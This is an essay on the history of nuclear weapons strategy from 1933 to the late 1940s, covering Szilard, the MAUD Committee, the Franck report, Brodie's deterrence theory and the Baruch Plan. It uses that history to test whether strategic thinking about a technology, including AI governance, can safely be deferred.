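# Did strategic thinking about past technologies arrive before the decisions that mattered?

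## What it means for thinking to arrive before the stakes

Technology strategy is the work of figuring out what a new technology will lead to and what governments, companies and scientists should do about it. Some researchers who study advanced artificial intelligence (AI) argue that much of this work can wait, because they expect people and AI systems to eventually have far more capacity for it than today's few specialists. The 2026 essay *Which questions can't we punt* therefore recommends that the specialists concentrate on decisions that will be made before then. Deferral means leaving a question unanswered now because people or AI systems will be better able to answer it later.

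When the philosopher Toby Ord raised doubts about the idea in the discussion of *Which questions can't we punt*, the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt defended it with a historical analogy. He suggested that people living before the industrial revolution could reasonably have expected humanity to have much more capacity for thinking about space strategy by the time anyone reached the Moon. We can test that expectation against the histories of nuclear weapons, spaceflight, biotechnology and the internet by asking who had worked out what, when, and whether the people in charge took notice.

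The analogy is hard to fault as a claim about capacity. Analytic capacity means the people, methods, information and tools available for working out what a technology will lead to and what to do about it, and the world had vastly more of all four in 1969 than in 1750. But capacity can go unused or be used on other questions. It improves a decision only if someone does the analysis in time, the analysis addresses the right question, and it reaches the people deciding and changes what they do. This last condition is called uptake.

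Any of the three conditions (timing, finding the right question, and uptake) can fail while the others hold. On timing, Cotton-Barratt expects people to do useful things once they have become very easy, rather than as soon as they are feasible, and a decision may fall in between. Chlorofluorocarbons, once common as refrigerants, show how hard it can be to find the right question. According to the law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks*, industry was already using them on a large scale when the chemists Molina and Rowland discovered in the 1970s that chlorine from these gases destroys ozone in the upper atmosphere. No amount of earlier study of whether the gases were poisonous would have revealed this. On uptake, the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) covers hazards such as lead in petrol, mercury and tobacco smoke. In most of the agency's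 cases, somebody gave an early warning and nobody took preventive action.

Uptake is also the hardest condition to establish afterward. An archived memo may prove that an official received an analysis, but not that it influenced his decision, and governments often do what an adviser recommended for reasons of their own.

### Four dates

The decisions that matter most here are the hard-to-reverse ones: choices about a technology that later decision-makers could undo only at great cost, such as using a weapon, fixing a design or signing a treaty. The stakes are the large harms or benefits that depend on such decisions. They differ from one technology to the next, so a comparison needs some common measure, and four dates supply one:

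- **The first serious analysis.** Someone goes beyond noting that a device is possible and works out what would follow from it.
- **The first permanent group of analysts.** A lone paper can be early and still leave nobody to revise it when the technology changes.
- **The first hard-to-reverse decision.**
- **The first large harm or crisis.** This may come long after the decision that caused it, or on the same day.

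An analysis has a lead if it came before the decision it bore on and a lag if it came after, both measured in years. The same body of work can have either, depending on which decision is counted. Most work on nuclear strategy came after the bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945, so it has a lag relative to that decision. But Bernard Brodie, the RAND Corporation and others had done much of the thinking before the United States and the Soviet Union decided to build their large missile forces, which gives it a lead over those decisions.

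Strategic thinking can arrive too late for one decision about a technology but in time for the next. It can then still do a great deal of good, unless the earlier decision has already settled most of what the later one was about. That possibility is a problem for deferral, because the first choices about a technology, made when analytic capacity is lowest, may also narrow all the later ones.

### Collingridge's dilemma

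David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, gave a reason to expect lags to be normal. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), he described a dilemma of control. While a technology is young, people can change it easily but do not know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. Later the effects are plain, but by then "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

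A technology's effects are hard to foresee early on because they depend on what people build with it and how they adapt to it, and neither has happened yet. Changing the technology later is hard because of what Collingridge called entrenchment. Firms, users and officials arrange their affairs around the technology and acquire an interest in keeping it. He thought the problem was worst where projects have long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and specialised infrastructure, and his cases included system-built tower blocks, nuclear power and the US space shuttle. Forecasting could add to the problem. In what he called the "hedging circle", energy planners assume generous growth in demand just in case and build power stations to match. Consumers then use the extra supply, so the forecast comes true because the planners acted on it.

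If Collingridge was right, the historical cases should show a trade-off between being early and being correct. Analyses written long before the decisions should be vague or dwell on effects that turned out not to matter much. Accurate analyses should tend to appear once the arsenal or the network is already in place. The dilemma gives reasons both for and against deferring a decision, because waiting improves knowledge but weakens control, and the balance depends on which changes faster. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a review essay on the global governance of AI, frames the question of when to act on AI in the same terms.

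*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) points out that Collingridge did not think the dilemma insurmountable. He advised decision-makers to keep several options open and to prefer technologies whose faults show up quickly and cost little to fix. Early analysts following this advice don't need to foresee a technology's effects in detail. They need only recognise which decisions will be hard to undo, which is often much easier. Genus and Stirling complain that writers on responsible innovation cite the dilemma far more than they engage with the rest of Collingridge's work.

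Technological risks since 1980 have proved easier to manage than the dilemma would suggest. *Social Control of Technological Risks* reviews some forty years of environmental and safety risks and finds that industrial democracies managed many of them well. One is civilian nuclear power, which Collingridge considered the strongest example of his dilemma. By the article's figures, radiation from the accidents at Three Mile Island and Fukushima caused essentially no deaths, while Chernobyl killed about 35 people soon afterwards and is projected to cause 4,000 early deaths from cancer. Engineers never understood every way a reactor could fail, but they built in several layers of protection, and a small number of technically competent organisations ran the plants.

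The article's explanation is that knowledge and control vary separately. Knowledge is good when a technology does harm through familiar physical processes, even if the device is new. Control is good when few organisations operate the technology, or when the danger comes from research that governments fund and can halt, as with the first experiments in recombinant DNA (DNA joined from different organisms). Both are poor when the harm depends on how large numbers of people choose to use a versatile tool. By this reasoning, early genetic engineering should have been among the easier technologies to govern and the internet among the hardest. Nuclear weapons fall somewhere between, because physicists could calculate the blast but nobody could calculate how rival governments would respond to it.

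### What a handful of cases can show

Studying four technologies can refute the claim that strategic thinking always arrives in time, or never does, and can show how an analysis reached a president or failed to. Four cases are too few to establish how often it arrives in time.

Even for that limited purpose, the choice of cases creates a bias. Historians write most about famous technologies, some of which are famous because of their crises, and write little about those that officials governed quietly and well. Hindsight also draws attention to the forecasters who were right. *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020), by AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, gives some idea of how much this matters. It looked for people who had acted against a severe and novel problem a decade or more ahead, without much feedback or support from other scientists. One researcher spent about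 half an hour on each of some 20 leads and scored them out of ten. None matched the 7.24 that the group gave the physicist Leo Szilard, who tried to prevent nuclear catastrophe before the bomb existed. Alexander Fleming's 1945 warning about antibiotic resistance came closest, at 7.11.

The survey did not score whether predictions came true. *The Population Bomb*, Paul Ehrlich's book of failed forecasts, scored 5.99, slightly above the 5.70 of the Asilomar conference, where biologists discussed the dangers of recombinant DNA in 1975. The scores are too rough for such a small gap to mean anything, but the two cases should be considered together because officials at the time could not know which warnings would prove right. A history that includes Szilard but leaves out Ehrlich makes early warnings look like a better guide than they were. The survey also found very little foresight that developed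 without feedback. Even the Swiss, planning a mountain redoubt against an invasion that had not happened, could study other countries' wars.

Successful prevention distorts the record in the opposite direction. If scientists foresee an accident and stop it, the result looks the same as if there had been no danger. *Social Control of Technological Risks* acknowledges this problem in the cases of recombinant DNA and of particle colliders that a few physicists feared might destroy the Earth. In both cases experts assessed the risk, the research went ahead and no catastrophe followed. Sound judgement or luck could equally explain that outcome. The European Environment Agency's first volume, in 2001, neglected the related problem of false alarms, in which governments regulated as a precaution and later found that they had not needed to, so the agency covered them in its second volume.

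Cotton-Barratt's analogy also makes it easy to mistake general growth in knowledge for growth in strategic thinking. Physics, metallurgy and computing advanced enormously between 1750 and 1969 and helped put people on the Moon, but very little of that work concerned what states should do in orbit or whether anyone could own lunar ground. A fair test counts only the work that addressed such decisions, and that work may have grown far more slowly than the technology.

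### Earlier comparisons

Most earlier writers who compared AI with past technologies were looking for lessons on how to govern it. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear case. She searched two scholarly databases, a preprint server and the web by keyword for works in English, then followed up their reference lists. She kept works that were mainly about the risks or governance of AI and drew explicitly on nuclear history, strategy or institutions. She excluded works that engaged too little with any nuclear case or theory, made no recommendations, or only proposed extending existing international law to military AI. This method favours authors who already thought the comparison worth making, so the number of works doesn't show how apt the comparison is.

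Hatz sorts the works into four problem areas. One group covers the early development of a transformative technology, especially the years between the discovery of fission in 1938 and the first bomb test in 1945. Another covers international security and strategy, and includes a proposal to adapt nuclear deterrence so that rival states could threaten to sabotage each other's most advanced AI projects. A large group covers international institutions and agreements, often using the International Atomic Energy Agency as a model or criticizing it. The rest draw on the nuclear industry's domestic safety rules, including its special arrangements for accident liability.

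The works on the early years bear most directly on timing. In one of them, Ord (2022) noted that Soviet spies had thoroughly penetrated the Manhattan Project. He concluded that a leading AI developer could not count on a long, secret head start to do its safety research at the last moment.

Critics of the nuclear analogy object that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military hardware, whereas AI is general-purpose software, largely in private hands and hard to monitor. Hatz replies that an analogy can be useful without a close likeness. It can supply concepts, such as deterrence and stability, for describing how two rivalries differ. People can also use it to avoid repeating what failed, and they can learn even from a nuclear policy that would not work for AI. And people today can propose something as bold as international control of atomic energy without seeming absurd, because statesmen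 seriously discussed that idea in the 1940s.

This is a good defence of the analogy as a source of ideas, but it gives less support to a forecast. We can infer from the bomb when strategic thinking about AI will mature only if the two technologies are alike in whatever governed the timing, namely how many groups were building them, how secretly, and how fast. Hatz also cites warnings in the literature that history offers no direct counterfactuals, that the bomb is a single case, and that the surviving record may be biased. She adds that AI is changing so quickly that which part of nuclear history is most relevant may change before researchers finish studying it.

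Comparing several technologies makes the conclusions less dependent on one case. Allen and Chan's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2017), a report for Harvard's Belfer Center, compared how the US government had managed nuclear, aerospace, cyber and biotechnology. According to Hatz's summary, they stressed goals such as preserving American leadership, supporting peaceful uses and limiting catastrophic risk. Those goals concern results, which a government can achieve by improvising or by thinking ahead.

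Harding (2024), in *AI Needs You*, chose different cases: spaceflight and the United Nations treaty on outer space; in vitro fertilisation and the British commission under Mary Warnock that considered it; and the internet before and after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Harding, who has worked in both technology and politics, rejects the common comparison of AI to the atomic bomb, and her cases give her hope that democratic societies can steer AI. Her examples also have limits as models. *Architecture Without an Architect?* observes that space travel and the early internet opened up unknown territory, while AI mostly transforms activities that existing jurisdictions already cover. A reader who knew only the space treaty and the Warnock commission would also form a very different estimate of how often people heed warnings than one who knew only the European Environment Agency's files on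 lead and mercury.

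## The atomic bomb before its first use, 1933 to 1945

More than five years before an atomic bomb fell on a city, two physicists had worked out roughly how such a weapon would work, what it would do to the people nearby and how a government might use it to deter an enemy. Scientists did much of the early thinking about what was at stake, the deaths the bomb would cause and the arms race that might follow, but few of them had any say in what their governments did.

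### Szilard's chain reaction

An atomic bomb gets its energy from a chain reaction, in which a neutron, one of the particles in an atom's nucleus, splits a heavy nucleus and releases energy and more neutrons, which split further nuclei. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of this in London in 1933, when nobody yet knew of a material that could sustain such a reaction. Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, had just dismissed atomic power as "moonshine". *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) recounts that Szilard took the idea more seriously partly because he had read an H. G. Wells novel in which atomic weapons favour the attacker so heavily that nations form a world government to control them.

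Szilard applied for a patent in 1934 and gave it to the British Admiralty in 1936 to keep it secret. Ord can find no strategic effect of the patent. The Soviet physicist Lev Landau had the same idea independently in 1934, and the patent played no part when Britain later began work on the bomb.

In December 1938 the German chemist Otto Hahn discovered fission, the splitting of uranium nuclei, and published the result almost immediately. Once the news spread, Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each realised within about a week that a chain reaction might be possible. Szilard had thought of a chain reaction more than five years earlier, but he could do little with the idea without knowing about fission.

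He now tried to keep the subject secret. In March 1939 he and the physicist Edward Teller met Fermi in New York to decide whether to publish their results. Fermi wanted to publish but accepted the majority's decision not to. Joliot-Curie's team in Paris published two papers anyway. The second showed that fission released enough neutrons for a chain reaction. A week later German officials held a secret meeting on fission, and their war office started a project.

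Szilard had more success with later discoveries. He persuaded Fermi not to publish measurements showing that graphite worked well in a reactor, and he persuaded Louis Turner to hold back a paper on what we now call plutonium. The Germans had measured graphite wrongly, so they depended on heavy water from a Norwegian plant that the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. Secrecy may not be why they failed to correct their mistake, since Soviet physicists published accurate figures for graphite in an American journal in 1940 and the Germans don't seem to have noticed. The Germans also worked out for themselves, by July 1940, that plutonium could make a bomb.

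Szilard's best-known effort was the letter that Albert Einstein signed in August 1939 to warn President Franklin Roosevelt about the bomb. Roosevelt appointed an Advisory Committee on Uranium, which first met on 21 October with Szilard present, according to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (the Smyth Report), the US government's 1945 account of the project. Ord describes the committee as badly run and short of resources.

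Katja Grace studied all these efforts for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which summarises her conclusions, credits Szilard with several important, correct predictions. She could not establish whether he meant the patent to hide the idea or to bring it to the military's attention, but it did neither. His campaign for secrecy probably slowed the German project in expectation, though this may not have mattered much, because that project fell far behind for unrelated reasons. The letter alerted Roosevelt, but his committee does not appear to have caused American work to speed up later.

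### Frisch, Peierls and the MAUD Committee

Whether anyone could build a bomb depended on the critical mass, the smallest amount of material that can sustain a chain reaction. In May 1939 Francis Perrin, an associate of Joliot-Curie, published an estimate of 44 tons, or 13 tons with a casing to reflect neutrons inwards. No aircraft could have carried such a weapon. Early in 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists working in Britain, considered nearly pure uranium-235 instead. This lighter form, or isotope, makes up about 0.7% of natural uranium. They estimated its critical mass at about a pound.

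In March 1940, Frisch and Peierls explained the implications of an atomic bomb to the British government in the *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum* (1940). They expected the blast to destroy the centre of a big city and the wind to carry lethal radioactivity for miles. They proposed squads with measuring instruments to keep people out of the contaminated area. Since the bomb would probably kill large numbers of civilians wherever it was used, they thought it might be unsuitable as a weapon for Britain.

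Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls wanted Britain to start production at once. They argued that Germany might already be working on a bomb, that no practical shelter could withstand the explosion, and that the best reply to a German bomb would be a threat to retaliate with a British one. Separating the uranium would take months at least, so Britain could not wait until it knew that Germany had a bomb. This is the central argument of nuclear deterrence, although the two men wrote, "We do not feel competent to discuss the strategic value". They did not consider what would happen after the war, when several countries might hold such weapons permanently.

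The memorandum led Britain to set up a committee of scientists under the code name MAUD. The MAUD Committee (1941) reported in July that a uranium bomb was practicable and likely to be decisive in the war. Its members took the bomb's destructive power and its effect on morale as reasons to make every effort to build one. Ord has compared their main estimates with what the United States later achieved:

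| | MAUD estimate, 1941 | American result, 1945 |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium in one bomb | about 10 kg | 64 kg |
| Energy released | 3,600 tons of TNT | about 13,000 tons |
| Cost of the separation plant | $20 million | at least $870 million |
| Running cost per bomb | $1.4 million | about $97 million |

The estimate of the explosion was therefore too low by a factor of about four, and the factor is still about four with the figure of 15,000 tons that Burr (2005) gives in *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II*. Ord considers the estimate close enough for practical planning, and the Americans used more uranium than their design strictly needed. The estimate of the plant's cost was too low by a factor of more than 40. The comparison is fair because the committee had in mind a plant producing a kilogram a day, and by the end of the war the Americans were producing at about that rate, enough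 for a 64 kg bomb every two months. The committee also expected the material for a first bomb by the end of 1943.

The physicists could calculate an explosion from measured properties of uranium, but the cost depended on an industrial process that nobody had run on a large scale. Frisch and Peierls had admitted that they lacked the experience to estimate that cost. Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, had said in 1939 that making a bomb would mean turning the United States into one huge factory. He was closer than the MAUD Committee on the scale of the work, but wrong to think this ruled out a bomb. The committee's optimism may have helped, since a government that knew the true cost in 1941 might have refused to start.

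The British findings reached American decision-makers by two routes. Lyman Briggs, who chaired the Uranium Committee, filed the report without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, flew over to find out why nobody had replied and told the physicist Ernest Lawrence, who took up the cause in Washington. Ord gives Oliphant much of the credit for what followed. But Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime research, had received a draft through the London liaison office in July, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Bush took the findings to Roosevelt on 9 October 1941. Expert analysis therefore reached the president within three months and changed what he did about pursuing a bomb.

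### Policy for a few, production for thousands

At that meeting Roosevelt told Bush to move quickly on research and development but not to start production without further permission. Bush also told him that British scientists advised their government on how to use the weapon. Roosevelt decided that American scientists would not do the same, and reserved such questions for a small committee. Ord, citing Richard Rhodes's history of the project, writes that Bush then instructed the scientists not to consider, discuss or suggest policy.

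The committee, later known as the Top Policy Group, had five members, all of whom had other wartime duties. Bush listed them in a March 1942 report to the president, *Bush's Letter to Roosevelt*: Vice President Henry Wallace, Secretary of War Henry Stimson, Army chief of staff George Marshall, the chemist James Conant and Bush.

US spending on the bomb project they oversaw rose from about $15 million in the three years before September 1942 to about $1.8 billion in the three years after. Employment peaked in June 1944 at around 125,000 people, nearly one in a thousand Americans. There is little sign that policy work grew anywhere near as fast. In December 1942, Bush recommended in *Present Status and Future Program* that the president ask Congress for at least $315 million. On international relations after the war, he recommended only that the president give instructions "at the appropriate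 time".

In September 1944 Roosevelt told Bush some of his conclusions about post-war relations in front of Lord Cherwell, Winston Churchill's scientific adviser. Bush complained afterwards, in a *Memorandum to Dr. Conant*, that the president "had thought the matter only part way through". Bush and Conant had just given Stimson their own paper on the subject. According to *Bush's Memo of Conference*, Bush told the president that he expected open publication of the science after the war and hoped the Russians would take part. So the group did produce some strategic thinking, but it came from the two technical members, three years after the group was formed.

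Ord thinks shutting the scientists out was a large mistake. In his view, they produced much of the best thinking on atomic policy at the time, and the government could have commissioned written advice from them without promising to follow it. Asking these scientists what their country should do with the bomb would have revealed little more to them, because they already knew how it worked. This weakens the obvious defence of Roosevelt's rule, which is secrecy.

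### Would the atmosphere burn?

Physicists did answer one question about the bomb's dangers in time. In the summer of 1942, Oppenheimer, Teller and a few colleagues were studying whether a fission bomb could set off a still larger explosion by fusing light nuclei. Teller noticed that the bomb would create temperatures never before reached on Earth. He worried that the heat might start a self-sustaining fusion reaction in the air or the sea, in which case a single test would destroy all life.

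Oppenheimer took the possibility of a runaway reaction to his superior, the physicist Arthur Compton, who later recalled thinking that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to run such a risk. The group immediately did further calculations, from which Teller and the others concluded that a runaway reaction was impossible and had looked possible only because Teller had chosen very cautious assumptions. The first test took place in July 1945, about three years after this analysis.

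It helped that the question was one of physics and that the people who could answer it were building the bomb themselves, so they didn't have to persuade a distant official. But Ord points out that secrecy ruled out outside review, so a calculation on which everyone's survival depended got less independent checking than an ordinary journal article. The scientists also wanted the bomb for their country and may have been inclined to believe it was safe. Ord suggests that the project could have asked one group to argue against proceeding and another to repeat the analysis independently.

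His evidence that such precautions were worth taking is a mistake from 1954. Scientists at Los Alamos, the weapons laboratory, assumed that one isotope of lithium would contribute nothing to a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo. It contributed a great deal, and the bomb exploded with three times the predicted force. They had spent longer on that calculation than on the 1942 one, and by then they knew more about fusion. The mistake is a good reason to doubt that a small group checking its own work could have brought the risk of error below one per cent, though it doesn't show that the 1942 answer was unreliable, since errors differ in kind as well as in size.

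### The race with Germany

Many of the scientists joined the project because they believed they were racing Adolf Hitler to the bomb, but the German leadership decided in June 1942 not to attempt a full-scale programme. Haydn Belfield, a researcher on global catastrophic risk, gives three reasons for that decision in *Are you really in a race?* (2022). The work would have taken three or four years, too long to affect the war. It would have needed materials and labour that arms production required elsewhere. The physicist Werner Heisenberg also could not guarantee that the reaction would stay under control.

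Ord defends the scientists' decision to race Germany to the bomb. Germans had discovered fission, their project had early government support, and the country had the industrial means, since it spent more on its V-2 rocket than the Americans spent on the bomb. Ord argues that, given what people outside Germany knew, the risk of Hitler alone having atomic weapons justified the effort, though he accepts that signs of American work slightly accelerated the German programme.

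Belfield mostly agrees about the start, and when a reader accused him of hindsight, he replied that the scientists' actions between 1939 and 1942 were defensible. He objects that nobody seriously tried to find out whether Germany was racing to build a bomb, and that the work continued after evidence showed it was not. In late 1944 Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, learned from a British colleague that there was no German programme to deter. He resigned, the only scientist to do so for that reason, and officials threatened him with deportation if he told his colleagues why.

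The documents support Belfield's account of the failure to check on the German programme. In 1940 Frisch and Peierls had explained how to look for one by following Germany's purchases of uranium and the movements of Klaus Clusius, a Munich professor who had invented the best method of separating isotopes. Two years later Bush told Roosevelt that he did not know how far the enemy had got and had "taken no definite steps toward finding out". Ord also finds it puzzling that Britain and the United States spied so little on a programme they feared enough to sabotage.

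It is less clear that better intelligence would have stopped the project. Ord thinks some scientists might have left if they had known in 1942. But the MAUD Committee had already given its government another reason to continue. Its members wrote that even if the war ended first, no country would want to be without such a decisive weapon unless everyone disarmed. Belfield suggests that without the race the bomb might have arrived perhaps ten years later, possibly after Joseph Stalin's death, when international control would have had a better chance. He acknowledges that this is conjecture. Judging by the committee's argument, governments would have wanted the bomb in peacetime too, though perhaps not at such a cost.

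### Proposals from the scientists, 1944 and 1945

Bohr made the most ambitious attempt to prevent an arms race. He wanted the United States and Britain to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before using it, and to make the Soviets partners in a new international order. In 1944 he put the case to Roosevelt in writing and, according to Ord, won him over. Churchill rejected the idea outright because he opposed any concession to the Soviets, and Roosevelt never made the offer.

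Bohr's analysis came a year before Hiroshima and reached both Roosevelt and Churchill, so bad timing does not explain its failure. In hindsight, the plan would have given away little, because Soviet spies were already passing the technical secrets to Moscow. Ord is unsure whether it would have prevented the Cold War, or even whether it was a good idea given what people knew in 1944. Governments took up international control again only after the war, in the Baruch Plan, which failed.

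The other proposals came mainly from the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, where scientists had finished much of the laboratory's work on the bomb and had time to think. In November 1944 a committee there under Zay Jeffries, an industrial metallurgist, completed a report on the future of nuclear research and industry. The report also called for an international authority to control atomic weapons, but it had no visible effect on policy. Younger scientists at the laboratory organised their own seminars on the bomb in 1945, despite Army orders to meet only in twos and threes, according to the CERN Courier.

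The government did not create a body to consider the bomb's use and its consequences until the spring of 1945, when it set up the Interim Committee under Stimson. Its scientific panel consisted of Compton, Fermi, Lawrence and Oppenheimer. By early June the committee had recommended using the bomb against Japan as soon as possible and without warning. Compton briefed the Chicago staff on the committee's findings on 2 June, which set off a burst of activity, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*.

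The physicist James Franck chaired a group of seven that included Szilard. Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) finished their report on 11 June. They argued that a surprise attack on Japan would make an arms race inevitable, and that only international control could prevent one. Like Frisch and Peierls, they felt they had to apologise for raising the subject, and wrote at the start that they did "not presume to speak authoritatively on problems of national and international policy".

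The report was addressed to Stimson, but according to the Nuclear Museum, it is uncertain whether he ever saw it. Eugene Rabinowitch, who helped write it, remembered feeling surrounded by "a kind of soundproof wall". In any case, the report came about ten days too late to influence the Interim Committee's recommendation.

The Interim Committee did consider sparing Japanese cities, however, and asked its scientific panel to look for a harmless demonstration that would persuade Japan to surrender. The panel's four physicists considered several suggestions and reported on 16 June that they saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". The scientists also disagreed about the long-term effects of using the bomb. Most thought it would set a dangerous precedent, but Teller argued in July that seeing the bomb's effects might make people more determined to keep the peace. Ord thinks both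 effects are real and doesn't know which is stronger. Earlier and better access to officials would have given the Chicago scientists' arguments more weight, but it might not have changed the decision.

Szilard made a last attempt in July. In his first draft of *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President*, he asked Harry Truman, who had succeeded Roosevelt in April, not to use atomic bombs at all in the current phase of the war. It gathered 59 signatures in Chicago. To win more support, he rewrote it to ask Truman not to use the bombs unless Japan had been told the detailed surrender terms and still refused to surrender. The final version of 17 July had 70 signatures, including his own. According to the Nuclear Museum, it spread quickly at the Oak Ridge plant in Tennessee until military authorities stopped it on the grounds that it implied that a usable weapon existed.

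Truman never saw the petition. Ord and Belfield say that James Byrnes, the new secretary of state, blocked it. Other accounts say it moved slowly through the Army and stalled at the War Department. Later in July the Allies did publicly demand Japan's surrender, but did not mention a new kind of weapon.

Byrnes had earlier told Szilard that Congress would want to know what the two billion dollars spent on the bomb had bought. Ord calls this a terrible reason to use the bomb. It is also a clear case of what Collingridge meant by entrenchment. The government put off most of the policy questions while it built the factories, and by the time it considered them, the factories' cost had become an argument for using the bomb.

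### The four dates

- **First serious analysis:** March 1940, when Frisch and Peierls wrote their memorandum. Szilard foresaw the weapon in 1933, but his patent dealt with the reaction and not with what governments should do about it.
- **First permanent group of analysts:** none before Hiroshima. The wartime committees were temporary or consisted of officials with other jobs. RAND began work in 1946.
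- **First hard-to-reverse decision:** the use of the bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945, more than five years after the memorandum. The commitment to large-scale production in 1942 made it more likely, but until August 1945 the government could still have stopped and lost only money.
- **First large harm:** the same day. About 70,000 people died immediately in Hiroshima, and the toll reached about 140,000 within five months.

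## Nuclear strategy and the growth of the arsenals, 1945 to 1968

At the end of 1945 the United States had two atomic bombs. By 1967 it had 31,255 nuclear weapons, with an average yield about 27 times that of the Hiroshima bomb. A war between the United States and the Soviet Union could have killed hundreds of millions of people by 1960. But the government now had people whose full-time job was to think about what the weapons were for, which it had lacked during World War II.

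The official counts come from the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* and, for 1967, the Department of Defense's *Increasing Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2010). Each row lists the main ideas and commitments since the row above.

| Year | US stockpile | Ideas | Commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | Scientists' warnings of an arms race | Bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki |
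| 1950 | 299 | Deterrence by a protected retaliatory force (1946) | Failure of international control (1946); decision to develop the hydrogen bomb (1950) |
| 1955 | 2,422 | Study of the vulnerability of bomber bases (1954) | First hydrogen bomb test (1952); a large bomber force |
| 1960 | 18,638 | Distinction between striking first and striking second (1958); theory of surprise attack (1960) | Missile programmes; first integrated war plan (1960) |
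| 1967 | 31,255 | Study of whether defences could limit the damage (early 1960s) | Large missile forces; the Moscow–Washington hotline (1963) |

The American nuclear stockpile was less than 1% of its eventual peak in 1950, about 8% in 1955 and about 60% in 1960. Factories built more than 7,000 weapons in each of 1959 and 1960, or nearly 20 a day. An idea that reached officials by 1955 could still have shaped almost the whole arsenal, but by 1960 most of it had already been built.

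### Brodie's case for retaliation

Six months after Hiroshima, Brodie, Wolfers and colleagues (1946) circulated a draft of *The Absolute Weapon*, a book of essays by Yale scholars. Its editor, Bernard Brodie, had until then written mainly about sea power. In one of his chapters, *Implications for Military Policy*, Brodie (1946) set out the theory of deterrence that most later strategists built on.

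Robert Oppenheimer had called the bomb a weapon for aggressors. Brodie agreed that defences would fail, since a country might shoot down nine bombers out of ten and still lose its cities. But he noticed that Oppenheimer assumed the aggressor need not fear retaliation. An aggressor who did fear it would know that even victory would bring him more destruction than any defeated nation had ever suffered. A good chance of retaliation, or merely the aggressor's belief in one, would be enough to deter him.

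Until then the military's main purpose had been to win wars, Brodie wrote, but "from now on its chief purpose must be to avert them". The first step was to make sure that the United States could retaliate after an attack. He wanted a separate force spread over many large military reservations, with its bombs and aircraft or rockets stored underground where possible. It would have its own communications, and its commander could act without orders once he was certain that atomic bombs were hitting the country, because the leaders in Washington might be dead. Brodie thought that if both sides could retaliate, it would matter relatively little which had more bombs.

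Michael Krepon (2014), in *Brodie at the Beginning*, judges that nobody foresaw the nuclear future better than Brodie, though some of his predictions were wrong. Brodie expected rivals to have the bomb within five to ten years, but the Soviet Union tested one after three and a half years, in August 1949. He also wrote at length about how armies would invade, or resist invasion, after the cities had been destroyed. Letting a commander retaliate on his own authority makes retaliation more certain but also makes a mistaken launch more likely, a risk that became one of the strategists' main worries a decade later.

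One copy of the draft is dated 25 March 1946 and marked as belonging to General Dwight Eisenhower, then the Army's chief of staff, so the analysis reached him within six weeks. The cover does not show whether he read it or whether it influenced him. Brodie complained that he saw no public evidence that the American military had begun to think in terms of atomic war.

### The Baruch Plan

Frederick Dunn, who directed the Yale institute, explained in his introduction to the same book why a treaty on atomic weapons would be so difficult. States would have to join voluntarily, and the more of them kept their promise, the more any one of them would gain by breaking it. Inspection looked like the only promising safeguard, but it would have to be practically infallible. If states merely suspected that it was failing, they might start building bombs in secret as a precaution.

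A few weeks later, a group under Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, and David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, suggested a way around the problem. The Acheson–Lilienthal report of March 1946 proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could make material for bombs. Any such plant run by a country would be a violation, so inspectors would not have to work out what the country intended to do with it. Oppenheimer supplied many of the report's ideas, and scientists whom Roosevelt had excluded from policy during the war were now helping to write it.

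The financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations in June, adding a rule that no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The Soviet Union wanted the United States to give up its bombs first, but Washington would not do so until the controls were working. In December ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. This amounted to defeat because the plan could not work without the Soviets.

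The United States had nine bombs at the end of that year, so the proposal, which had become official American policy, came early enough to have prevented almost the entire arms race. In *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe studied the episode and found that a very dangerous technology can win broad support for radical schemes, but that the support may be shallow or cynical. They also found that secrecy played a part, possibly a harmful one, and that policymaking looked more like muddling through than grand strategy.

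Better analysis might not have saved the plan. In August 1945 Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb, and he had little reason to trust an authority in which the United States and its allies would have a majority. Niels Bohr's proposal to approach the Soviets before using the bomb might have had a better chance, but by 1946 it was too late to try.

### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet test of 1949 led some American scientists and officials to call for a hydrogen bomb, the fusion weapon that Oppenheimer and Teller had considered in 1942. Such a bomb could be hundreds of times as powerful as a fission bomb. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of American nuclear weapons, asked for the opinion of its General Advisory Committee, a group of scientists and engineers chaired by Oppenheimer. At the end of October 1949, all eight members present advised against an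 all-out effort to develop it.

They gave both moral and strategic reasons. They argued that such a bomb had no natural size limit, so its main use would be to destroy whole populations. Six members thought the United States should never build one. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted the United States to invite other countries to join it in renouncing the weapon. The majority used the same reasoning as Brodie. It argued that if the Soviets built a hydrogen bomb anyway, the United States could retaliate adequately with the fission bombs it already had, which numbered 170 at the end of that year.

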